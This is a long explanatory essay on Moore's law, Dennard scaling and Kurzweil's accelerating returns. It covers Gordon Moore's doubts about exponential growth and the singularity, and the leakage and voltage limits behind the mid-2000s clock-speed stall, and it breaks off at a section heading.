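# Gordon Moore's doubts and the mid-2000s clock-speed stall as evidence against accelerating returns

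## What do Moore's law, Dennard scaling and the law of accelerating returns each say?

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and technical change becomes too fast to foresee. Its best-known forecaster, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, expects it in 2045 and bases his forecast on the exponential growth of computing power. Most people know that growth as Moore's law, after Gordon Moore, the chemist who co-founded the chip maker Intel. Moore said that such growth must end, and he thought the singularity unlikely. In 2004 and 2005 processor clock speeds stopped rising after decades of increase, and a sceptic could cite the stall as evidence that the end had arrived. The strength of that evidence depends on what was supposed to grow, and people have used "Moore's law" to mean several things.

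A transistor is a tiny electronic switch in which the voltage on one terminal controls whether current flows between two others. An integrated circuit, or chip, holds many transistors, other components and the wiring between them on one piece of silicon. A processor is a chip that carries out instructions. A regular electrical pulse, called the clock, synchronizes its parts. Clock speed is the number of clock cycles per second, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion cycles per second.

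Single-thread performance is how fast a processor completes one sequence of instructions that cannot be split among cores, the separate processing units on a chip. It equals clock speed times the average number of instructions completed per cycle, so a 3 GHz processor that averages two instructions per cycle completes six billion a second. Clock speed alone does not determine how fast a program runs, because a processor may complete several instructions in one cycle or need several cycles for one instruction.

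### Moore's law

In 1965 Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early Californian chip maker. Integrated circuits were then expensive, and the military was their main buyer. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, an article for the trade magazine *Electronics*, Moore (1965) argued that integrated circuits would become the cheap way to build electronics.

Moore's argument was about the cost of each component. Making a chip costs roughly the same whether it carries ten components or fifty, so adding more lowers the cost of each. But defects fall at random across the silicon, so a circuit that takes up more of it is more likely to be ruined by one, as Mollick (2006) explains in a history of the law. The yield, which is the share of chips that work, therefore drops as circuits grow. To use invented numbers, if a chip costs $10 to process, ten components at a 90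 per cent yield cost $1.11 per working component, fifty at 70 per cent cost 29 cents, and two hundred at 10 per cent cost 50 cents. The cost per working component follows a U-shaped curve, and fifty is the cheapest of these three counts.

In 1965, the cost per component was lowest on chips with about 50 components. Moore observed that this number had grown by "roughly a factor of two per year", while better manufacturing lowered the cost per component for chips of every size. He expected the number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much as in 1965, and 65,000 by 1975.

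Moore drew his line through only five points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. He later described the forecast as a jump from about 60 components to about 60,000. Microprocessor Report (2004), a trade newsletter, complained that the original numbers do not add up, since 50 doubled ten times is 51,200. They fit better when counted from the single transistor of 1959, where Moore's line began. Six doublings from there give 64 components in 1965, and sixteen give 65,536 in 1975.

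Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke the growth down into its sources. Annual doubling since 1959 implied a roughly 65,000-fold increase in components per chip. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines let designers pack components about 32 times more densely. Together these account for a factor of 640. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness", meaning mostly that designers had stopped wasting space between components. Of the sixteen doublings, area supplied a little over four, finer lines five, and cleverness nearly seven.

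Moore saw no reason for chip area or line width to stop improving soon. But he expected at most one more factor of four from cleverness, because the newest memory chips had almost no empty space left. In *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) recalled rounding cleverness's share of the growth to a half. Without that half, each doubling would take twice as long, so he changed the predicted doubling time from one year to two.

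He expected the change by the end of the decade, based on a type of memory chip that Intel was then developing. Those chips failed because stray radiation from their packaging corrupted the data, and the change came at once. By Moore's count in 2005, there were nine doublings in the first decade instead of ten, and later ones came about every 21 months. Mollick found a slower rate for memory chips between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s, with a doubling every 26 months, but he counted transistors per square millimetre, which leaves out growth in chip size.

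Moore's law describes the number of components on the most economical chip, not the largest possible number or the chip's speed. Both distinctions matter for the later dispute. Moore did not keep strictly to the first, since he picked the most complex circuits on the market for his later graphs. Intel's *Press Kit* states the economic condition more loosely, describing a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost".

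Moore's law describes a trend in the chip industry and doesn't follow from any physical principle. Moore attributed its persistence to competition. Each new generation of chips cost less to make per component, so a company that fell behind had a worse product and higher costs. Chip makers planned to keep pace with the trend, and this planning helped it continue.

### Doubling times

A quantity with a doubling time of d years grows over t years by the factor

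2^(t/d)

Moore's first forecast was that the number of components would double every year for ten years (t = 10, d = 1). That is growth by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, which turns 60 components into 61,440. If the number doubled every two years instead, it would grow by a factor of 2^5, or 32, over the same decade, and 60 components would become 1,920.

Over long periods, small differences in the doubling time d produce enormous differences in component counts. Microprocessor Report started from 50 components in 1965 and projected three versions of Moore's law to 2004. Doubling every 12 months gives 27 trillion components, every 18 months 3.3 billion, and every 24 months 37 million. Intel's 2004 Pentium 4 had 125 million transistors, and its expensive Itanium 2 had 592 million. The newsletter judged the 24-month version about right. That comparison is a little unfair to Moore, since he never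 applied the two-year rate to the first decade. Ten annual doublings followed by 29 years at the slower rate give about 1.2 billion components, one doubling more than the Itanium 2 and about three more than the Pentium 4.

### Where the 18 months came from

The most quoted version of Moore's law has a doubling time of 18 months. Moore told a conference of circuit engineers, "I never said 18 months. I said one year and two years" (Moore, 2003, *Keynote Transcript*). He attributed the 18-month figure to Dave House, a colleague at Intel.

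House gave his own account at a public event in September 2005, which Microprocessor Report (2005) transcribed. He said that a doubling of transistors every two years "wasn't very useful in selling microprocessors", but that it allowed processor performance to double about every 18 months, and Intel promoted that figure. Listeners, he said, then applied the 18-month figure to transistor counts. Moore, who was on stage with him, agreed.

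A year earlier, Microprocessor Report had offered a different origin for the 18-month figure, saying that people had split the difference between Moore's 12 and 24 months. House's version deserves more weight because he was there, Moore confirmed it, and it gives a technical reason. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* quotes Moore explaining House's reasoning that performance grew faster than the transistor count because the transistors were also getting faster. Moore's plot of Intel processors since 1971 showed performance doubling about every 20 months, close to House's figure.

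The 18 months thus belong to a forecast about speed, and one that needed faster transistors as well as more of them.

### Dennard scaling

Dennard scaling is the rule behind the faster transistors: when transistors shrink and their voltage falls in proportion, they run faster while power per unit of chip area stays constant. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and five colleagues set out the rule in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974). The MOSFET is the kind of transistor that nearly all modern chips use. Moore had similarly remarked in 1965 that shrinking a circuit lets it run faster for the same power per unit area.

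*Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (The Shape of Code, 2026) argues that the component count could not have grown for decades without Dennard scaling, because a chip with ever more transistors would have melted. The Chip Letter, however, dates the end of Dennard scaling to around 2006 and notes that Moore's law continued afterwards. Both can be right if Dennard scaling was necessary for adding transistors and raising their speed at the same time. A designer who gives up the extra speed can add more transistors without overheating the chip.

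### The law of accelerating returns

The law of accelerating returns is Kurzweil's much wider thesis that information technologies improve exponentially, and that the rate of growth itself rises, across successive technologies. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) is its best-known statement, and in it Kurzweil counts both chip speed and cost-effectiveness among the "returns". He treats Moore's law, the shrinking of transistors on integrated circuits, as one episode of this growth, and calls integrated circuits the fifth hardware technology to carry it.

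In the formula above, d is constant. Kurzweil's thesis implies that d shrinks over time, so even a two-year doubling that continued forever would be slower than the thesis predicts.

He also applies the idea to technical progress in general. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he says the rate of progress doubles every decade and concludes that the 21st century will bring 20,000 years of progress. The Long Now Foundation (2005) reported the same figures from another of his talks. Counting each decade at the rate reached by its end gives a similar total of 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years at the starting pace. There is no agreed measure of a year's worth of progress, whereas the transistors on a chip can be counted, so evidence can most directly test the thesis's claims about hardware.

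The word "singularity" comes from mathematics. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), published on a University of Southern California website, explains it as the point where a function breaks down, usually because it grows toward infinity. In Kurzweil's use, the function is the rate of progress. The analogy is loose, because an exponential curve has a finite value at every date, even if its growth rate also grows exponentially. Kurzweil predicts that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human can, and that by 2045 humans will merge with machines, multiplying human intelligence a billionfold.

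### Five quantities

In 2005 Moore told Engineer Live that many people had applied his law to anything in the industry that grew exponentially. Even Mollick, who writes about how the law's meaning has shifted, opens by defining it as a doubling in "the speed of computers", measured by transistors per chip.

In December 2004, Microprocessor Report observed that Intel's retreat from higher clock frequencies had led some people to pronounce Moore's law dead. The newsletter objected that the law describes "component integration, not clock frequency", which was correct by Moore's wording in 1965 and 1975. But the objection leaves open whether computers would keep getting faster, or cheaper for a given speed, and Kurzweil's argument depends on more than a rising number of transistors.

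Suppose a manufacturer replaces a one-core 3 GHz chip with a two-core 3 GHz chip of the same core design at the same price. Clock speed and single-thread performance stay the same. Operations per second double, both per chip and per dollar, at least for work that both cores can share. If the new chip costs twice as much, the gain per dollar disappears. While processors had a single core, House's "performance" could mean either the speed of one instruction sequence or the output of the whole chip, so his figure appears twice below.

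| Quantity | What it measures | Claim that concerns it |
|---|---|---|
| Components per chip | Transistors and other parts on the most economical chip | Moore's law: doubling every year (1965), then every two years (1975) |
| Clock speed | Cycles per second | Dennard scaling: smaller transistors run faster at constant power per unit area |
| Single-thread performance | Speed on one sequence of instructions that cores cannot share | House's 18 months, for single-core processors |
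| Operations per second per chip | Combined output of all the cores | House's 18 months, for single-core processors |
| Operations per second per dollar | Computing speed that a given sum buys | Law of accelerating returns: exponential growth at a rising rate, across successive technologies |

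## What did Gordon Moore say about the end of his law and about the singularity?

In speeches and interviews over two decades, Moore expressed three doubts that bear on the singularity. He doubted that exponential growth could last, that another technology would easily replace silicon, and that machines would soon match human beings. Later writers have sometimes treated these doubts as one. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), a Stanford University student project, presents a remark Moore made in 2005 about exponentials and his 2008 answer about the singularity as parts of a single argument. Moore kept the doubts separate, arguing the first two in detail from his long experience in the chip industry and admitting that he could not explain the third.

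### The end of exponential growth

In February 2003, the year before clock speeds began to stall, Moore told the International Solid-State Circuits Conference that "no physical quantity can continue to change exponentially forever". He said that anyone who projects such a curve far enough arrives at some kind of catastrophe.

He illustrated this with forecasts he knew to be absurd. Chip makers build many chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cut it up. In 1975 Moore said that wafers had been growing about as fast as chips and that he expected them to keep growing. On that trend, they would have been 57 inches across by 2000. A colleague at Intel pointed out that this had not happened, and Intel supplied a doctored photograph of the giant wafer. When Moore retold the story in 2006, the industry was using wafers about 12 inches (300 millimetres) across.

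In another example, Moore described how he had once plotted the industry's revenue against world gross domestic product and found that the lines crossed in 2017. "So at that time we took over the entire economy," he told the 2003 conference. That date doesn't follow from the other figures he gave in the speech. He said the chip industry was growing at 14 per cent a year and was about 1 per cent the size of the American economy. At that rate it would need 35 years to grow a hundredfold, so even if the American economy stopped growing, the industry would not match it until about 2038. Intel's transcript is missing the word that would identify the revenue, and Moore may have drawn his lines during years of faster growth. The crossing date depends heavily on which years one extrapolates from, which supports his point.

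The examples show that an exponential trend must eventually slow, but they don't show when. One trend in the same speech had sped up. Chip makers had long introduced a new generation of manufacturing technology about every three years. Each generation narrowed the lines on a chip to about 0.7 of their former width, which doubles the number of components in a given area. Moore would have expected that pace to slow, but the interval had shortened to two years. He explained in 2006 that companies had recognized the three-year pattern and were trying to get ahead of it.

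Kurzweil accepted the general principle. He put Moore's aphorism "No exponential is forever . . . but we can delay 'forever'" at the head of the epilogue to his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. Their dispute is therefore about when the growth ends and whether anything replaces it.

When Moore gave a date, it was usually about ten years away. *Moore's Law to rule for another decade* (Kanellos, 2003) quotes him calling another decade "probably straightforward". In March 2005 he told reporters that doubling might slow to once every three or four years. The next month, in an interview for his article's fortieth anniversary, he said that transistors were approaching the size of atoms and that the industry had another 10 to 20 years before it reached a fundamental limit. The news report on the interview opened by declaring Moore's law dead on his authority. That is a strange reading of his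 answer, because 10 to 20 years at one doubling every two years allow five to ten more doublings, or growth by a factor of 32 to 1,024.

By Moore's count, people asked him at least a hundred times that year when his law would end. In the 2006 chapter, he answered, "Not very soon". He wrote that he had always been able to see how engineers would manage the next two or three generations and could now see four, but that he could see only a decade or so ahead.

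That last admission explains most of his dates. In *The Law That's Not a Law*, an interview for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Courtland (2015) told Moore that he had predicted the end several times. Moore replied that he had "never quite predicted the end of it". He said there had always seemed to be a wall beyond the next couple of generations, but the walls kept receding. His ten-year forecasts therefore mostly reflected how far ahead chip engineers could plan, and they are weak evidence about when the growth would stop.

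By 2015 Moore thought the remaining limits would be harder to overcome. He recalled that the cosmologist Stephen Hawking, on a visit to Silicon Valley, had named the finite speed of light and the atomic nature of matter as the limits of chip technology. Moore agreed, and expected the industry to be very close to both within a couple of generations. He saw his law "dying here in the next decade or so", a date at the far end of the range he had given in 2005.

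Moore did not expect progress to stop abruptly. In 2003 he said that the trends would "degrade rather gracefully", and that he had halved the growth rate in 1975 "and nobody cared". He also suggested making chips bigger once transistors could shrink no further.

Bigger chips would keep Moore's law going in its literal sense, since the law is about the number of components per chip. They would do much less to lower the price of computing, on which Kurzweil's thesis depends. Moore noted in 2006 that finished silicon had cost around a billion dollars an acre for as long as he had been in the business. At a constant price per acre, a chip with twice the area holds twice as many components and costs about twice as much, so the number of components per dollar stays the same. Computing had become cheaper mainly because manufacturers packed more components into each acre. Moore did tell Courtland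 that manufacturers would keep cutting costs for quite a while after components stopped shrinking, but he didn't say how quickly.

### His record on predicted limits

Moore had expected limits before, and he enjoyed telling audiences how wrong he had been. Most of his mistakes concerned lithography, the process of printing circuit patterns on silicon with light. It is hard to print anything finer than the light's wavelength, so he once thought that lines one micron wide (a thousandth of a millimetre, or a couple of wavelengths of visible light) were about the finest anyone would print. When the industry moved to ultraviolet light, he guessed that the limit would be a quarter of a micron. "We went through that so fast it wasn't a barrier at all," he said of the one-micron limit in a question-and-answer session reproduced in *The first 40 years of Moore's Law* (2005).

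Others had made the first mistake too. In Scientific American's 1997 interview *Gordon E. Moore*, Moore said the old "conventional wisdom" had put the limit of printing with light at one micron. By then manufacturers could print a quarter of a micron, and Moore thought that light would also work for 0.18 and probably 0.13. After that he saw "three equally unattractive alternatives, maybe four". *More on Moore* (2005) quotes a 1995 passage in which he described the problems below 0.2 micron as "formidable".

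He was more specific in Semiconductor Digest's *Moores Law extended*, where he said that optical methods were getting near their end at about 0.13 micron and that using light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (0.193 micron) to make lines of that size would be "pretty difficult". Intel was backing extreme ultraviolet light, which has a far shorter wavelength, as the successor. The old method lasted longer than he had estimated. By the time of the 2003 speech, manufacturers were using 193-nanometre light in production and had a 90-nanometre process running in volume, while extreme ultraviolet was still at the prototype stage.

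His other mistakes had nothing to do with light. The table includes both kinds, as Moore told them in 2003 and 2006.

| Limit that Moore expected | His reason | What the industry reached |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers three-quarters of an inch across (about 1959) | The silicon was too poor in larger wafers | About 12 inches by 2006 |
| Insulating layers 100 nanometres thick (about 1968) | Random unevenness would ruin thinner layers | 1.2 nanometres by 2006 |
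| Lines one micron wide | Wavelength of visible light | 90-nanometre process by 2003 |
| Lines a quarter of a micron wide | Wavelength of ultraviolet light | 90-nanometre process by 2003 |
| Manufacturing machines costing $1 million | Chip makers could not afford more | More than $10 million for a lithography machine by 2003 |

The insulating layers surprised Moore more than the line widths did. He had assumed that atoms would settle on the silicon at random and leave thin spots, but silicon reacts with oxygen to form an even layer. Moore, a chemist, admitted he should have realized this. The expensive machines turned out to be affordable because their output had grown along with their price.

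Moore was no better at judging other people's forecasts. At a conference in 1964, Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predicted 250,000 logic gates (small circuits that carry out basic logical steps) on a single wafer. Moore's team at Fairchild was struggling to make a handful, and he thought the prediction ridiculous. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments predicted that the industry would make 750 million gates a year, which Moore thought perceptive. Knowles was right, and Haggerty's number was far too low. The two forecasts were also hard to reconcile. At 250,000 gates per wafer, the industry's annual output would have fit on 3,000 wafers. At the $10 per wafer that a third speaker expected, making them would have cost the whole industry $30,000.

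Moore also misjudged the home computer. He told the Dutch computing magazine *Computable* (2005) that he had turned down an Intel engineer's proposal for one because the best use the engineer could suggest was storing recipes. He had forgotten that his 1965 article more or less predicted such machines. Techdirt's *Interview With Gordon Moore* (2001) notes that he had admitted to *Technology Review* that he wasn't very good at predicting the future.

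In nearly all of these errors, Moore underestimated what engineers would achieve, so a defender of Kurzweil could reasonably discount Moore's later warnings. But the sample is biased, because these are stories Moore told about his own mistakes, and a limit that held would have been less interesting to tell. In 1975 he also predicted that growth in component counts would slow, and it did, even sooner than he expected.

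The limits Moore got wrong came from the methods of the day, which engineers improved, but the size of atoms is a different kind of obstacle. Insulating layers became about 80 times thinner between Moore's calculation around 1968 and the 1.2-nanometre layers he described in 2006. Making them 80 times thinner again would give a layer of 0.015 nanometres, much thinner than a single atom. Engineers could replace the material or redesign the transistor, as Moore described, but they could not thin the layers that much again.

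### Power and the clock stall

The 2003 speech is also the best evidence of what Moore knew about the coming stall. He said his graph of Intel's processor performance showed "really, no sign of decelerating" and that, if anything, the latest part of the curve had sped up.

He then turned to power. Processors were giving off as much heat as a fairly bright light bulb, and he did not want a laptop that used a kilowatt. He worried more about leakage current, which flows through a transistor even when it is switched off, because the power it wasted was rising on a steep exponential. Engineers had held power down mainly by lowering the supply voltage. Switching power varies with the square of the voltage, so going from 5 volts to 1 volt cuts it by a factor of 25. Moore suspected that these reductions would stop at around one volt, because a digital signal needs some minimum voltage to stand out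 from electrical noise. He added that he had been wrong about many other limits.

Dennard scaling requires voltage to fall in proportion to transistor size. If the voltage stops falling, designers can't keep raising the clock speed without making the chip hotter. Moore named leakage and a voltage floor, two of the main causes of the stall, in the same speech in which he saw no slowdown in performance, but he didn't connect them. He expected new insulating materials and a redesigned transistor, whose controlling terminal wrapped around three sides of the silicon, to reduce leakage dramatically. Asked whether those two changes would be enough for chips with billions of transistors, he said they certainly would not, and that circuit designers would have to find savings too.

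Two years later, after the stall had begun, Moore came closest to discussing it in a conference call with journalists that Computable reported on. The article contains mistakes, such as giving the doubling time in his 1975 revision as 18 months instead of two years, but it quotes him directly on this subject. Moore said that controlling power use was very important and that the industry had to do something about it. He recalled that a few years earlier Intel's chief technology officer had extrapolated the power curve and found that future processors would need nuclear reactors to run them.

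Moore said that designers could improve chips' performance without raising their power use or clock speed, and gave processors with two or more cores as an example. He treated the end of rising clock speeds as an engineering problem that the industry already had an answer to, not as a sign that computing as a whole was slowing down. He did not say how much of the lost speed multicore processors would recover, which depends on how well a program's work can be divided among cores.

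### What could replace silicon?

Kurzweil's thesis depends on a new hardware technology taking over whenever an old one reaches its limits. Moore's doubts about successors to silicon therefore challenge it more directly than his general remarks about exponentials do.

After the 2003 speech, a questioner asked about computing with light and with DNA. Moore answered that such methods usually suit only a narrow kind of problem. He called quantum computing "a very long way from being a practical way to compute anything" and said he would be surprised if it ever became practical. His main argument was that silicon technology was the product of well over $100 billion of research and development, and a rival would have to match its capability more or less in one step.

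He put the same investment at a couple of hundred billion dollars when he spoke to reporters in March 2005, and at more than $100 billion that April. He evidently meant an enormous amount rather than a measured total, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.

He also had a technical objection. Researchers could already build individual transistors from carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon atoms, and he accepted that they might be very fast. "But can you connect a billion of them together?" he asked in the session that *The first 40 years of Moore's Law* reproduces. Lithography makes the transistors and their wiring together, but building devices one at a time, from the atoms up, requires another way to wire them. His objection still left nanotubes a possible smaller role, replacing the metal wiring between silicon transistors. *Moore says nanoelectronics face tough challenges*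 (2005) reports his view that replacing silicon "won't be easy", which is weaker than saying it can't happen.

The history of Moore's own company, Intel, is a counterexample, because it shows that a new technology can start small and displace an established one. In the late 1960s computers stored data in magnetic cores, small rings of magnetic material, and semiconductor memory was the new competitor. Organizers of magnetics conferences used to invite Moore so that the audience could look over the competition and laugh at it. Intel's chips eventually won on both cost and performance. According to Fortune's *Live Moira Gunn Interviews Gordon Moore at Intel Developer Forum* (2007), the company tried three technologies and succeeded with one that was hard enough to keep rivals away for seven years, but not so hard that Intel ran out of money first.

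Moore had raised the case of magnetic cores himself, but he drew a different lesson from it. Replacing them took a huge investment even though, by his account, the industry had seen no big investment before. Any replacement for silicon would have to compete with a technology that has far more money and experience behind it. His view has held up so far, since commercial processors are still made of silicon more than twenty years later.

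His argument is weaker against a successor that builds on silicon manufacturing. He pointed out that silicon techniques were spreading into other fields, such as chips that analyse blood or genes, and that new materials kept extending the ordinary transistor. In 2015 he told Courtland that graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms, was "very interesting" and that some nanotechnology products might have a role, but that several billion transistors on one silicon chip would still be hard to beat.

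Designers can also make computers faster without a new material by arranging silicon transistors differently, and Moore expected them to. He described the freedom that billions of transistors would give a circuit designer as "absolutely phenomenal". If both of his expectations hold, transistors will stop shrinking before a replacement for silicon is ready, and further gains will have to come from design and cheaper manufacturing. Growth would then be slower than Kurzweil predicts, though Moore never worked out by how much.

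### Machine intelligence and the singularity

Moore discussed machine intelligence in several interviews from 2005. Engineer Live asked him whether computers would ever approach the processing power of the human brain, and he answered that they were "going in the wrong direction to do that". He said that computers had been designed to solve problems in a particular way and that every attempt at artificial intelligence had fallen short.

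Moore told reporters in March 2005 that human intelligence works "in a dramatically different fashion than Von Neumann computers". A von Neumann computer, the standard design since the 1940s, stores its instructions and data in memory and carries out the instructions one after another. Moore said the brain works in a "highly parallel and relatively sloppy" way that suits its purpose.

This objection is to one design of computer, so it would apply at any clock speed but is weaker if the design changes. The graphics processors that now run most AI computation carry out thousands of operations at once, and they often store numbers at low precision to gain speed. They are still very different from brains, but they are more parallel and less precise than the processors Moore had in mind. His remark about failed attempts at AI predates today's language models by more than a decade and is little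 evidence about them.

Moore did not cite the difficulty of writing software as a reason to doubt thinking machines, even though fast hardware needs the right programs to be intelligent. He told Scientific American in 1997 that he did not understand why software should be fundamentally different from hardware, where Intel's engineers could predict fairly well when a design would be finished. When the interviewer suggested that the difficulty of writing large programs might limit demand for fast computers, he said he supposed so and added that the industry "seems to muddle along okay".

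Moore's only direct statement about the singularity appeared in June 2008, in an *IEEE Spectrum* special report on the subject that included short comments from well-known technologists. In the edited copy that Andy Ross posted, Moore's comment begins "I am a skeptic." He did not believe that "this kind of thing is likely to happen, at least for a long time", and added, "I don't know why I feel that way." But he also said that human evolution had involved much more than intellect, and that people can manipulate their fingers and other parts of their bodies. He could not see how machines would close "that overall gap", even if engineers made them cleverer than people.

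The Stanford University student project reports this as an argument about the complexity of the human brain, but Moore was talking about the whole human being, especially the body. The difference matters because Moore allowed that machines might surpass people intellectually, which is the core of the usual definition of the singularity. Someone who accepts that possibility and still doubts the singularity needs to explain why physically clumsy machines could not bring it about.

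Moore's point about dexterity might count against the singularity because an AI that designs better chips would still need factories, and building and running them takes physical work. But people could do that work, so robots' poor dexterity would slow the process without necessarily stopping it. His point is stronger against Kurzweil's separate prediction that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human can. If "everything" includes tying a shoelace or repairing a pipe, an AI without dexterity would not fulfill the prediction, however intelligent it is.

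The roboticist Rodney Brooks, writing in the same special report, also considered dexterity important. He listed four abilities that any true artificial general intelligence would need: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. He thought that all four together might take 10 years or 100, but he saw no reason why humanoid robots should not have dexterous arms and hands by the middle of the century. Brooks built robots for a living, so he was better placed than Moore to judge this.

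Not all of Moore's colleagues at Intel shared his view. HPCwire's *Intel CTO* (2009) reported that Justin Rattner, then the company's chief technology officer, said machines could ultimately match human intelligence.

Moore made his 2008 comment about three years after clock speeds had stopped rising, but he didn't mention clocks, transistors or the end of his law in it. He did not cite the stall as evidence against the singularity in any of his statements from 1995 to 2015. The argument from limits in the special report came from another contributor, Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer maker Palm Computing. He wrote that exponential growth "requires the exponential consumption of resources", that such consumption always meets limits, and that intelligent machines would be no exception.

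## Why did processor clock speeds stop rising in 2004 and 2005?

Clock speeds stopped rising because faster chips had become too hot. Smaller transistors switch faster, and for decades engineers raised the clock speed with each new generation of chips. Later in that period they also lowered the voltage, which held down the heat. Soon after 2000 they could hardly lower the voltage any further, so raising the clock speed made chips hotter.

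### How Dennard scaling held heat constant

Dennard (1981) recalled that a small research group at IBM began working out in 1970 how to use new printing methods that were expected to produce much finer circuits. The group's 1974 paper describes how to shrink a transistor by a factor of k. The designer divides every voltage and every length, including the thickness of the insulating layer, by k. The designer also multiplies by k the concentration of impurity atoms that give the silicon its electrical properties.

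The voltage has to fall as transistors shrink because the electric field inside a transistor depends on voltage divided by distance. At the same voltage, a transistor one-fifth the size would have a field five times as strong and would not switch properly. If voltage and distance shrink by the same factor, the field stays the same and the small transistor behaves like the large one.

The effect on heat follows from a formula for the power that a circuit uses in switching. Capacitance (C) is the amount of charge that a part of the circuit stores per volt. Each switch charges or discharges that capacitance, which takes energy proportional to C times the square of the voltage (V). If this happens f times a second, then

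switching power ∝ C × V² × f

Capacitance is proportional to a component's area divided by the thickness of its insulation. The area falls by k² and the thickness by k, so C falls by k. V also falls by k, so V² falls by k². The frequency can rise by k, because each transistor has less charge to move and takes less time to move it. The power per transistor therefore changes by

(1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k²

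Each transistor also takes up 1/k² of its former area, so k² times as many fit in the same space. The two factors cancel, so power per unit of area doesn't change. Dennard and colleagues reached the same result by multiplying voltage by current, and concluded that even with many more circuits on a chip, "the cooling problem is essentially unchanged".

They tested the recipe with k = 5. They made transistors with insulating layers 100 and 20 nanometres thick and measured the current at each voltage. After they rescaled the smaller transistor's voltages and currents by five, its curves closely matched those of the larger one. A chip made this way could hold 25 times as many transistors in the same area and run them five times as fast on the same power.

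The paper also names two things that do not improve as chips shrink, wire delay and leakage current. Thinner wires have more resistance, so a signal takes as long to travel along a shrunken wire as it did along the original, which may limit the benefit of faster transistors. The group said that designers of room-temperature chips would have to accept that leakage behaviour "does not scale as desired". In 1974 this mattered mainly for memory chips, which store data as small charges that can leak away.

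### Clocks rose faster than the transistors did

Chip makers did not follow the recipe closely. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, a 2005 paper by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues at Stanford, Intel and IBM, describes what they did instead. From the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, manufacturers kept the supply voltage at 5 volts so that new chips would work with existing equipment. The move to CMOS, a type of circuit that draws current mostly while it is switching, made this possible by cutting a processor's power roughly tenfold. After the mid-1990s, the voltage fell in step with transistor size, to about 1.3 volts in the 130-nanometre generation.

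Power density still rose about thirtyfold, partly because clock speed roughly doubled with each generation, whereas Dennard scaling alone would have raised it only 1.4 times. Designers got the rest by rearranging the processor, mainly with deeper pipelines. A pipeline handles each instruction in stages, like an assembly line, and the clock can run faster if each stage does less work. Intel's Pentium 4 took this furthest. According to Chao's *Preface* (2001) to an issue of Intel's technical journal, the chip doubled the pipeline depth to 20 stages and started at 1.3 to 1.5 GHz.

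When voltage falls on schedule, doubling the clock speed each generation instead of raising it 1.4 times multiplies the heat produced per unit of area by about 1.4. Processors were therefore approaching the limit of what the industry could cool even before Dennard scaling failed.

### Leakage and the voltage floor

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its controlling terminal, the gate, passes a level called the threshold voltage. The supply voltage must be well above the threshold, because the difference drives the current that switches the next transistor. Kim, Austin, Blaauw and colleagues (2003), in *Leakage Current*, give this approximation for the highest frequency at supply voltage V and threshold Vt:

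f ∝ (V − Vt)^1.3 / V

Suppose a chip has a supply of 1 volt and a threshold of 0.3 volts. A shrink of k = 1.4, the usual step between generations, requires a supply of about 0.7 volts. If the threshold stays at 0.3 volts, the formula gives a frequency about 31 per cent lower, which cancels most of the speed the shrink should have added. To keep that speed, the designer must also lower the threshold to about 0.21 volts.

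But the current through a transistor doesn't drop to zero below the threshold. Electrons in warm silicon have a range of energies, and a few always have enough to cross the barrier that should stop them. A lower threshold means a lower barrier, and the number of electrons that get over it grows exponentially:

leakage ∝ 10^(−Vt/S)

S is the reduction in threshold voltage that multiplies leakage by ten. Taur (2002), in *CMOS design near the limit of scaling*, puts its ideal value at 60 millivolts at room temperature. In practice it is higher, and he uses about 100 millivolts for a chip running at 100°C. At that rate, cutting the threshold from 0.3 to 0.21 volts multiplies leakage by about eight. A second shrink, to 0.15 volts, brings the total increase to about thirtyfold.

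Kim and colleagues estimated that raising the threshold voltage by 100 millivolts cuts leakage to about a tenth but makes switching about 15 per cent slower. Designers could use slower, low-leakage transistors for most of a chip and fast, leaky ones where speed mattered most, which eased the conflict between speed and leakage but did not remove it.

Making transistors smaller doesn't lower S, because S depends on temperature. Taur wrote that this kind of leakage "follows directly from fundamental thermodynamics". The IBM group had noted in 1974 that dividing the temperature by k would in principle solve the problem. For a fivefold shrink, that means cooling a chip from room temperature to about −213°C, which would have changed how electrons move through the silicon and upset the rest of the recipe. Better manufacturing had overcome most of the limits that Moore misjudged, but it could not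 change the energy of electrons at room temperature.

Taur worked out how low the threshold voltage could go. On a chip with 100 million transistors, he allowed each one to leak a few tens of nanoamperes when switched off, for a total of a few amperes, or a few watts at 1 volt. This leakage limit set a minimum threshold of about 0.2 volts and, for a fast chip, a minimum supply of about 1 volt. Moore had reached a similar limit in 2003 by considering electrical noise.

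Electrons were also escaping through the insulating layer under the gate. Bernard Meyerson, a chief technologist at IBM, said in May 2004 that "classical scaling is dead". The Kurzweil Library's *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall*, a news summary on Kurzweil's website, quoted him and added that the most critical parts of a transistor were only five or six atomic layers thick. Electrons pass through such thin layers by quantum tunnelling, at a rate that rises exponentially as the layer gets thinner. A different insulating material could reduce this leakage, and Kim and colleagues thought that new materials might bring it under control by 2010, but a new insulator would not stop the leakage caused by a low threshold voltage.

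Kim and colleagues found that by 2003 the power chips lost to leakage was approaching the power they used for switching. Leakage also heats the chip, which can increase leakage further. In *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) judged that fast processors had reached the turning point in the 90-nanometre generation, at a supply of 1 to 1.2 volts. Lowering the supply and threshold voltages again would increase the power lost to leakage by more than the lower supply voltage saved.

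### Why cooling then capped the clock

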